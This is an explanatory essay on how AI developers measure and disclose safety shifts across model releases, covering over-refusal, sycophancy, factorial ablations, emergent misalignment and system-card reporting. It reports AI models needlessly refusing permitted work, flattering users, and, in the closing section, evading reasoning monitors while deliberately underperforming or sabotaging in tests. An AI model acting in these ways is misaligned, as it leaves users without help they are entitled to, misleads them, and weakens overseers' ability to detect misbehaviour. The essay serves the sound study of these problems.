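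In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon and, separately, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Most of the report's first 90 pages concern severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These risks need their own tests, but the results don't show whether the model has become more willing to answer a novelist's or a nurse's questions.

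### Safe completions

The threshold picture leaves out partial answers. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as the policy allows and leaves out the dangerous part. Someone who asks how to build a powerful firework might get an explanation of how fireworks burn and why amateurs get hurt making them, without a recipe or quantities. The method suits requests that could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose, because the model no longer has to guess the purpose before deciding whether to help at all.

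Partial answers make refusal counts a poor measure of safety. Suppose an old model refuses 40 of 100 ambiguous prompts and answers the other 60 in full, and 10 of those answers contain details that the policy forbids. A new model refuses 5, answers 40 in full and partially answers 55, and only 4 of its responses contain forbidden details. The drop in refusals from 40 to 5 could alarm a reader who equates refusing with safety, but harmful answers have also fallen, from 10 to 4. The refusal count would still be 5 if many of the partial answers had contained forbidden details.

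The count can also be wrong in the other direction. When a pharmacist asks about a drug interaction, a model may give two vague paragraphs and a hotline number instead of refusing. A test that checks only for refusals would pass that response, although the pharmacist got nothing useful.

Graders therefore need to judge the content of each response. On forbidden requests, they should check whether the response includes anything the policy rules out, which is roughly what OpenAI's renamed score measures. On allowed requests, they should check whether the response gives the help the policy permits. A two-way verdict is too crude for either check. In xAI's refusal test, for example, a separate model classifies whether Grok "assisted or refused", and a partial answer fits neither label well.

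### The GPT-6 Astra chart

A chart in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. A Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgemental caveats.

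An improvement in both safety and helpfulness is more informative than a fall in refusals. A model that had only become more permissive would gain on helpfulness and lose on safety, so Astra's improvement on both suggests that it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, or writes better partial answers. The shorter safety overview describes the helpfulness axis as avoiding unnecessary refusals to harmless requests, which is a narrower claim than the card's because a model can stop refusing without becoming helpful.

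However, a Pareto improvement in overall rates doesn't imply one in every category. Take an invented test with 500 harmful and 500 legitimate requests about each of two subjects, fraud and gore:

| | Safe on harmful requests, old → new | Helpful on legitimate requests, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% → 96% | 80% → 94% |
| Gore | 90% → 82% | 90% → 86% |
| Both together | 85% → 89% | 85% → 90% |

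The new model gives fewer needless refusals and fewer harmful answers overall, but more of both for gore. It needlessly refuses people writing horror stories more often and shows more gore to users who don't want it. A chart with one point per model would show only the overall result in the last row.

Astra's other results make such a reversal less likely for harmful answers. OpenAI breaks down its challenging prompts by category and reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. The tests that combine text with images include one exception, a lower score for hate, but OpenAI describes the difference as not statistically significant. A similar table of helpfulness by category would let readers check for a reversal there too.

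They would also need to know which users the rates describe. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often, and on a wider range of dual-use subjects (those with both legitimate and harmful applications), when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. That may be a sensible precaution, but a security researcher flagged by mistake could meet many more refusals than the chart shows.

Teenagers are another such group. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, including sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders. Those scores measure how well the model follows stricter standards, and the model could raise its scores by refusing a 15-year-old's ordinary questions about puberty or dieting. The tests for minors should have their own set of questions that the model is allowed to answer.

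### What needless refusals cost

Over-refusal is easy to overlook because the person affected usually just gives up. The harm can be serious. Someone who asks which symptoms of an overdose need an ambulance may be sitting next to a friend who has taken the pills, and a refusal wastes time. More often, a refusal spoils a piece of work. According to Lantern's summary of *Dual Standards* (2026), a study of content moderation in chatbots, researchers tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which of two responses was more heavily moderated. Gemini blocked every attempt on safety grounds, although the task produced no harmful content. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the whole task.

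Companies that build on a model pass the problem on to their own customers. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a reply advises the developer to have the app catch and handle refusals. It also warns that the model's explanation for refusing is less authoritative than an error message, so the developer may never learn the cause.

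The strongest argument for loosening is that harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that of a million requests about violence, 990,000 are harmless and 10,000 are harmful. A new model refuses 1% of the harmless requests, down from 2%, and answers 4% of the harmful ones, up from 2%. Although the rate of harmful answers doubles, the model gives only 200 more of them, while it answers 9,900 more harmless requests. The change is worthwhile if one harmful answer does less damage than about 50 needless refusals.

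For gory fiction that condition is probably met, since the usual harm is that an adult reads something unpleasant. It is clearly not met for instructions that would help someone attack a crowd, because the people who would suffer are not the ones who gain from fewer refusals. The same pair of changes can therefore be good in one category and terrible in another. A developer that wants credit for reducing needless refusals should publish both rates for each category and estimate how common each kind of request is in real use.

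## Finding which change caused a shift in behaviour

Separate scores for each category show where a model got worse, but not why. A developer that finds the cause can often remove it and keep the improvements from the same release. Otherwise it may have to withdraw the whole update, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. Training ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. One signal might reward correct answers and another safe ones, and the weight given to each affects how the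 finished model behaves.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations. To use the feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The offline tests generally looked good, and so did the live experiment. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers made many candidate versions and gave some users the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Those users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers felt the behaviour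 was slightly off, and some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI launched with favourable numbers, despite a few people's unfavourable impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's release note of 25 April mentioned science and mathematics problems, memory, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, but not the new reward signal. On Sunday night the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

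OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when live experiments looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, broaden its offline and live tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These promises are sensible, but they mostly help OpenAI notice a problem before launch. OpenAI did not promise to train versions with one change left out, which is the most direct way to find a cause.

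### Three accounts of the cause

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer post of 2 May gave a more complicated "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and reached a simpler conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

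These accounts are compatible but suggest different precautions. Testing the feedback signal alone for sycophancy could have caught the problem if that signal was harmful by itself, but might have found very little if the harm came from the combination of changes. OpenAI published no comparison of versions with and without each change, so the case is a plausible but undemonstrated example of changes doing harm together.

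Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that OpenAI's tests did not keep up with the growing complexity of its training, and that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose.

The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic also applied to it. OpenAI says the April update introduced the ratings signal, so that signal can't explain the March model's behaviour. Comparing the two versions would not reveal any cause of sycophancy they shared.

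Choosing between candidate models can also shift behaviour. Developers decide which updates to keep by *A/B testing*, which means comparing versions on randomly chosen users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* likens this to a step of reinforcement learning, because the developer keeps an update only if it improves the metric. If users like flattery, choosing the candidate they prefer will tend to select a flattering one. To check for this, OpenAI would have had to compare HH with the candidates it rejected.

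### Leaving changes out and testing combinations

An ablation removes one component of a system to see what difference it makes. A factorial design goes further and tests every combination of changes. Suppose that change A makes a model warmer and change B rewards it for good user ratings. The developer gives four versions the same test prompts and measures the share of harmful responses:

| | Without B | With B |
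|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 3% |
| With A | 3% | 8% |

Each change alone raises the harm rate by 1 point, and both together raise it by 6. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

interaction = (both − neither) − (A alone − neither) − (B alone − neither)

interaction = (8 − 2) − (3 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 4 points

A developer that tested each change only on its own would have expected a rate of 4%. Even if it assumed that the effects multiply, with each change raising the rate by half, it would have expected only 4.5%.

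Testing each change alone might not have revealed its effect. With 1,000 prompts per version, treated as independent samples, a rise from 2% to 3% is only about 1.4 standard errors. Each change could therefore seem harmless alone, while the two together produce a model that does harm four times as often as before. The interaction of 4 percentage points is more than three standard errors, so the same four tests would probably detect it.

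Leaving one change out of the finished model gives a different figure. The rate falls from 8% to 3% without A, and also without B. It would be wrong to report that each change caused 5 points of harm, because those would add up to 10 points, and the total rise was 6. The developer can accurately report that removing either change eliminates most of the harm, and can then decide which one to keep.

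Leaving out one change at a time fails when either of two changes is enough to cause the shift. If A or B alone raised the rate to 8%, and both together also gave 8%, removing just one would leave the rate at 8%, and neither would appear to have an effect. Testing each change alone would show that both raise the rate.

A full factorial design, which tests every combination of changes, would reveal both patterns, but the number of versions doubles with each added change. Three changes require 8 versions and ten require 1,024. With ten changes, a developer could test the old model, the finished model, the old model with each change added alone, and the finished model with each change removed, for a total of 22 versions. This would still reveal both patterns, but it would miss some interactions among three or more changes.

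The order of training can matter too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models trained only for safety, only for helpfulness, and for both in either order. It measures how much of the safety gain survives later helpfulness training:

safety persistence = [S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] ÷ [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)]

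Here S is the safety score. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the gain, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. In the experiments, the effects of safety training persisted. When safety training came second, the result was close to that of safety training alone, so a table that records only which changes a model received would leave out their order, which is important.

### Cheaper tests and their limits

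Developers can switch system prompts and filters on and off without retraining the model, so they can test many combinations. In July 2025 a code change brought old instructions back into the version of xAI's Grok that answers posts on X. The change was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run ablations and traced the offensive replies to three lines of the instructions. One line told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech in the same thread. The statement gives no harm rates for the separate lines, so it doesn't show whether any one of them was enough to cause the replies.

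Anthropic used the same method in April 2026, when users complained that its coding tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a prompt line that limited the length of its answers. These changes started on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm it. An ablation can find only the effects that the tests measure. Weeks of testing had found no regression from the length limit, and staff saw a 3% drop on one test only after they removed prompt lines individually and ran a broader set of tests.

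Changing a prompt also can't isolate what the model learned in training. In The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, points out that sycophancy learned in fine-tuning is stored in the model's weights and can't be switched off like a feature. A new prompt may still reduce the sycophancy, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit did, without the old prompt having caused it.

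A staged rollout gives the update to a small random group of users first. It can show that the release as a whole shifted behaviour, but not which change caused the shift. Any harm affects real people, and the metrics can miss problems. OpenAI's live experiment tracked ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three.

Developers can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models and three sycophancy tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They wanted to know whether sycophancy comes from preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people or other models rated higher. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of the later score. Preference training raised the score in only four cases,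 by 4.2 points on average. For one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose mostly after preference training, from 81.8% to 93.5%.

These results weaken the usual assumption that preference training is the cause, but they don't rule out OpenAI's ratings signal, which the open models never had. The answer also depends on the test. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models rarely gave up a correct answer under a simple challenge until after post-training. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested often did so, but under more elaborate rebuttals. In either case, comparing checkpoints shows which stage of training caused the shift, but not what within that stage caused it.

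OpenAI came closer to identifying which part of training caused a behaviour when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Staff then took pairs of training outputs for the same task, one with "goblin" or "gremlin" and one without, and checked how each reward signal scored them. The signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. A developer could audit its reward signals for gore or flattery in the same way, without retraining the model. The audit shows that a signal encouraged the behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour would have remained without that signal.

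### Whether a loosening stays where it was meant to

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as the model used creature words more often with that prompt, its use of them without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. A developer that trains a model to write erotica only for verified adults should check whether the training also makes the model more likely to write it for other users.

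Researchers have studied how training one behaviour affects others mostly with data that no developer would choose for a product. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure computer code and found that the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. These models still usually refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. Loosening a policy is more like training for compliance, so the likelier side effect is that the model also accepts requests the developer still wants it to refuse.

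Experiments on role play support that concern. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that training on 95 characters raised a model's role-play score from 19.62 to 27.32 but cut its refusal rate in safety tests from 98.46% to 74.78%. Similarly, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models on responses rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to keep every fact, made the models less reliable and more sycophantic.

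An informal experiment comes closer to a real loosening. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a small model trained on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with swear words. The model became cruder and less coherent in general, though mostly in harmless ways. Of the 75 responses that an automated grader rated worst, the author judged only 10 clearly malicious. The grader had marked down acceptable answers for swearing, and some of that bias remained after the author told it to ignore profanity. Such bias can make a loosening seem to have spread further than it did.

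The largest comparison found that spread depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the training domain. For 12 datasets they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no spread. They expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

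shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The Qwen shift may have been so small because the training method reached less of that model. A single summary rate again left out much of the detail. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on the field's usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

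Such findings can be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used risky financial advice to make a model misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Developers who compare two training runs need similar controls, or they may attribute a shift to gory content when longer answers caused it.

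Rao and colleagues also found little sign of the misalignment on StrongReject, because it appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions. A disallowed-content test could miss it for the same reason. After loosening a policy, the developer should therefore test the model on ordinary questions unrelated to the new permission, as well as on requests the policy still forbids.

Preventing a narrow change from spreading to other behaviour may be difficult. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules but found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small part of one model's internal activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of responses to zero, but the model no longer learned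 the narrow behaviour either. In the same experiments, a fixed amount of bad data did more damage when spread over four domains than the separate effects could explain. Both papers studied harmful training data, so neither shows that developers can't keep a loosened policy from affecting other behaviour.

Improvements may also spread from one topic to another. *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment* reports preliminary evidence that training on good answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy.

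### One training run, one model

To learn how its model would have behaved without a change, a developer has to train another model. This takes computing power and time, and the next release may be under way before the work is done. OpenAI found out why its models used words like "goblin" so often only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and GPT-5.5 used them even more often than GPT-5.4.

One extra run may not be enough, because two runs with the same data can differ by chance. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations only once, so their error margins leave out differences between runs. Repeating the runs would have needed far more computing power, even though they used a method that saves computing power by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

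Developers can save money by running ablations on a smaller model, but the results may mislead them about individual categories. In that study, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had almost the same average shift, 0.217 and 0.220. For sycophancy, however, the smaller model shifted by 0.005 and the larger by 0.116, so someone who tested only the smaller one would have concluded that sycophancy hardly changed.

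If a developer can do only one extra run for a release that combines a loosened policy with safety improvements, that run should leave out the loosening. If the improvements remain, the developer didn't need the loosening to get them. If they disappear, the developer has some evidence for shipping both, but should repeat the run before relying on that evidence.

### Reporting a shift with an unknown cause

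In August 2024, OpenAI told users of an updated GPT-4o that it would "like to tell you exactly how the model responses are different", but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. That was candid, but OpenAI could still have listed what it had changed and which behaviours it had tested.

A developer that doesn't know the cause can still report the size of the shift, everything that changed in the same release, how it chose the final version and which explanations it has tested. An invented entry might read: "The share of test responses containing disallowed gore rose from 2% to 8%. The release included new rules for fiction, a reward for user ratings and a shorter system prompt. Restoring the old prompt lowered the rate only to 7.8%. We have not trained a version without the other two changes, so we do not know whether either is responsible."

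The developer should write that a change "caused" a shift only after comparing versions with and without that change and ruling out chance. If the only evidence is timing and a plausible mechanism, "may have contributed" is accurate.

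## Writing the announcement, the release note and the system card

A developer can measure every change in a release and still leave most users uninformed if it publishes the bad results only in the system card. For example, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, it published an announcement, a release note and a system card the same day, but only the card disclosed that one of the new models had become worse in some areas.

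### The August 2026 update

The update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, and with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users. In its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised more focused answers and fewer factual errors, and gave figures for the second claim. On financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one error were about 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

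The safety passage comes near the end of the announcement and has no figures. It describes new protections for users OpenAI believes are under 18, such as training the model to avoid romantic role play with them and to encourage them to turn to people they trust. It links to the card for more detail but mentions no result that got worse. The entry for that day in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* covers factual reliability, focus, usage limits and a slider for how much thought Sol puts into an answer, but doesn't mention safety.

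The card compares both models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced:

| Test | June model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |

On these deliberately difficult tests, Sol's failures on gore rose by more than a third, from 173 to 235 per 1,000 responses. Its failures on sexual content roughly tripled, from 30 to 86 per 1,000 responses, as did its failures in the simulated self-harm conversations, from 33 to 99 per 1,000 messages. OpenAI treated all three changes as statistically significant.

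The card's wording makes two of these results hard to understand. OpenAI wrote that Sol performed comparably to the June model "with the exception of gore and disallowed sexual content", and that Luna did so "with the exception of gore". Sol's gore score fell and Luna's rose, so the same phrase describes a regression in one model and an improvement in the other, and readers have to check the table to find out which is which. The words "worse" and "better" would have made this clear. In May, OpenAI had at least marked significant changes in the table with asterisks, but it omitted the asterisks in August.

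OpenAI also didn't say whether it intended the lower scores for gore and sexual content. Newly permitted text should lower a score only if the graders are still applying the old rule. Unless they were, the drops are probably regressions, perhaps as a side effect of loosening the policy.

The company was clearer about Sol's result on self-harm, which it called a regression. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live tests and would investigate the disparity, a promise it had made in March and May. It did not comment on Luna's fall from 0.967 to 0.911, although Luna was about to become the default model for everyone on the Free plan.

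Both new models also scored below the June model, by smaller margins, on all four tests that combine text with images. OpenAI called Sol "on par" with its predecessor on these tests and reported only one minor regression for Luna, on extremism. Each difference may be noise, but a developer should state in the system card that every score fell.

### Gains that are not significant

The card introduced a set of tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran them on the earlier models too, so readers can compare the versions fairly.

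| Under-18 category | June model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

OpenAI wrote that the new models showed strong performance, "including gains" on age-restricted goods and sexual content. In the next sentence it called performance "broadly comparable" to the GPT-5.5 versions and reported no statistically significant differences. The two sentences are consistent if "gains" means only higher scores, but score increases that aren't statistically significant are weak evidence that the models improved.

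The choice of examples is also odd. Sol's score for sexual content rose by only 0.009, while its score for eating disorders, which OpenAI did not mention, rose by 0.173, from 0.635 to 0.808. That rise is large enough to cast doubt on the statement about significance. A score of 0.635 requires at least 52 graded responses, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to it. With 52 independent responses per model, the rise would be right at the usual 5% threshold, and with 100 it would be well past it. So either the test was very small, many of its conversations were related, or the statement is wrong.

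Emotional reliance is the only category in which both models scored lower than the June model. The drop is small and probably noise. According to the announcement, the model avoids presenting itself as a substitute for real-world relationships, but the closest test in the card shows no improvement.

OpenAI could have written: "Sol scored higher than the June model in five of six categories, with the largest gain on eating disorders (0.635 to 0.808), and slightly lower on emotional reliance. None of these differences is statistically significant." If the last sentence is true, the announcement can describe the new training for under-18s but should not imply that tests have shown it works.

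### Safeguards without a measured effect

When a model gets worse in one area, developers often point to a safeguard outside the model that makes up for it. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it applied an additional safeguard for sexual content, "intended to prevent graphic erotic content from reaching users in production". It tested the models with such safeguards switched off and gave no figure for how much this one blocks. It also didn't say whether "graphic erotic content" covers everything the test counts as disallowed sexual content.

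The missing figure matters because the number of failures that users see depends on both the model and the safeguard:

failures reaching users = model's failures × (1 − share that the safeguard blocks)

If the safeguard blocked 90% of disallowed sexual responses from either model, the June model's 30 failures per 1,000 test prompts would fall to 3, and Sol's 86 would fall to 8.6. Users would see far less of this content than the raw scores suggest, but still almost three times as much as before the update. To return to 3 per 1,000, the safeguard would have to block about 97% of Sol's failures.

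A safeguard offsets a regression only if the developer adds or strengthens it along with the new model. OpenAI described this safeguard in the same words in the May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, so the June model probably had it too. Unless OpenAI improved it over the summer, it did not offset the change from the June model to Sol.

A developer reporting a safeguard should run the same prompts through the model alone and through the complete product, and publish both failure rates. It should also publish how often the safeguard blocks text that the policy allows, such as sex education or a love scene, and list the products in which the safeguard is active. In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and to outside developers through its API, and the phrase "in production" leaves unclear whether the safeguard protected those developers' users.

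OpenAI has since shown that such tests are feasible. For the GPT-6 Astra card, it tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The card also reports a test in which the biosecurity group SecureBio assessed the model together with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99%. Because the card gives both rates, readers can see that the stricter system also blocked more harmless requests.

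OpenAI named no safeguard that protects adults from gore. It mentioned extra restrictions for users it believes may be under 18, but these don't protect minors it mistakes for adults.

### Improvements that nobody announced

Release notes can leave out safety improvements too. The note of 28 May 2026 on GPT-5.5 Instant covered style but left out the model's improved safety score for sexual content. According to the August card, failures on sexual content fell with that update from 164 to 11 per 1,000 responses, and failures on sexual content involving minors fell from 171 to 9.

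The May update thus seems to have fixed the regression on sexual content that OpenAI had disclosed in its card three weeks earlier. The announcement published with that card, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), had no safety passage, though it reported that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts. Users who read only announcements and release notes did not learn about the regression or its apparent fix.

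Some of the missing information came out informally. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a post by Michelle Pokras, a research lead at OpenAI, who wrote that the new version also improved on sycophancy, factuality and multilingual performance, but did not mention sexual content. These improvements are important changes to a chatbot, yet none of them appeared in the release note.

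Because of this omission, a romance writer whose request ChatGPT refused on 29 May couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed a rule, fixed a fault or made the model overcautious. A school that had blocked ChatGPT because of the May card had no reason to reconsider. Even the August card doesn't explain the rise, which may reflect a tightened policy or better compliance with the old one.

The next update, on 24 June, brought a large gain on one safety score and a possible loss on another. Its release note is about advice, planning and shopping. In the August card, the score for simulated self-harm conversations rose from 0.852 to 0.967, but the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.991 to 0.939, so failures rose from 9 to 61 in every 1,000. OpenAI did not discuss the fall because its August comments compared the new models only with the June version.

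If that test had about 116 prompts, as the May scores suggest, the June model failed about 7 of them and its predecessor failed 1. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the June model also failed the prompt its predecessor failed, and 0.07 if it did not. This evidence is borderline, but in such a serious category a developer should report the result and repeat the test.

### A disclosure table

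A developer can prevent these gaps by completing the same table for every release. The table adds test results, safeguards and a condition for reversal (the result that would make the developer undo the change) to the inventory of changes. The table below covers the August release of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a column for each change. "Unknown" means that the answer is not in OpenAI's announcement, release note or card.

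| | Gore | Sexual content | Simulated self-harm conversations | Under-18 protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | More disallowed gore in tests | More disallowed sexual content in tests | More unsafe messages in tests | Additional training and product limits |
| Old rule | Unknown; in February 2025, no extreme gore outside appropriate contexts | Unknown; in February 2025, no erotica outside appropriate contexts | Unknown | Under-18 principles in the Model Spec of December 2025 |
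| New rule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Intent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI calls the result a regression | Stricter behaviour |
| Users affected | Plus and Pro users in ordinary chats | Plus and Pro users in ordinary chats | Plus and Pro users in ordinary chats | Users OpenAI believes are under 18 |
| Result | 0.827 → 0.765 | 0.970 → 0.914 | 0.967 → 0.901; no increase seen in live tests | Higher in five categories, lower in one |
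| Uncertainty | Significant; interval unknown | Significant; interval unknown | Significant; interval and size of live test unknown | Reported as not significant; intervals unknown |
| Offsetting safeguard | None named for adults | Safeguard against graphic erotic content | None named for this result | Limits on sensitive content, break reminders, tools for parents |
| Measured effect of safeguard | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
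| Condition for reversal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI could have filled in the rules and its intent without running any tests, and calculated the intervals from results it already had. Measuring the effect of the safeguards takes more work, but a developer that relies on a safeguard to make a release acceptable should know how well it works.

Luna needs its own table because its results differ. Sol's higher reasoning settings need one too. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest setting, which accounts for most use, but the update also gave subscribers a slider to choose a higher one. The card doesn't show whether longer reasoning changes how much gore the model writes.

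The developer should set a specific condition for reversal before the launch, when it is not yet defending a product that people use. For sexual content, the condition might read: "We will restore the June model if more than 0.1% of live responses contain disallowed sexual content in any week." For self-harm, a deadline would have been more useful than OpenAI's third promise to investigate. OpenAI could have written: "If we cannot explain the difference between our offline and live results by 1 October, we will retrain the model."

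A developer can also state the condition under which it would reverse a deliberate loosening. For example, a developer that allows gory fiction for adults might promise to restrict it again if the age check lets through more than a stated share of minors.

### What belongs in each document

Each document has different readers, so the full table should not appear in all three. But no reader should have to open the system card to find out that a model got significantly worse.

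The announcement should name every statistically significant regression and every deliberate loosening, in the same passage as the safety improvements. In the most serious categories, such as suicide and sexual content involving minors, it should also name any fall larger than the developer's margin, even if the fall is not significant. For August, OpenAI could have written:

"In our hardest tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote disallowed gore and sexual content more often than the model it replaces. It also gave more unsafe responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, though we saw no such increase in live use."

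OpenAI would need to add whether it intended the first two changes. The announcement should also report losses as precisely as gains, so if it gives a percentage for factual errors, it can also give one for gore.

The release note should describe the changes users are likely to notice. The note of 28 May could have included the sentence "ChatGPT is now less likely to write sexual content that our policies forbid." If the developer also found more refusals of permitted scenes, the note should mention them. OpenAI sometimes puts safety information in release notes. On 3 September, for example, it told users that new monitoring of GPT-6 Astra might pause or stop a conversation. When an update has no system card of its own, the note should link to a table of scores so that readers don't have to wait months for the next card.

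The system card should contain the full disclosure table for each model, with the number of prompts, the confidence intervals, the statistical test and any change of grader. The surrounding text should state the direction of each change. If a rule has changed, the card should quote both versions, and the policy itself should carry a date and a link to the previous version.

The documents also have to agree. Before publishing, someone who did not write the announcement should compare each of its safety claims with the system card. In August, that reviewer might have asked why the announcement discussed safety but left out three significant regressions.

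### The GPT-6 Astra overview

OpenAI did better four weeks later in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The overview mostly lists improvements and new protections, but its fifth point begins, "GPT‑6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol." Monitorability here means how well OpenAI can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The sentence gives the direction of the change and the baseline. OpenAI then explains that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra escaped detection while deliberately underperforming or carrying out sabotage. OpenAI acknowledges that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and reports that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It promises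 further work but doesn't use this to play down the result.

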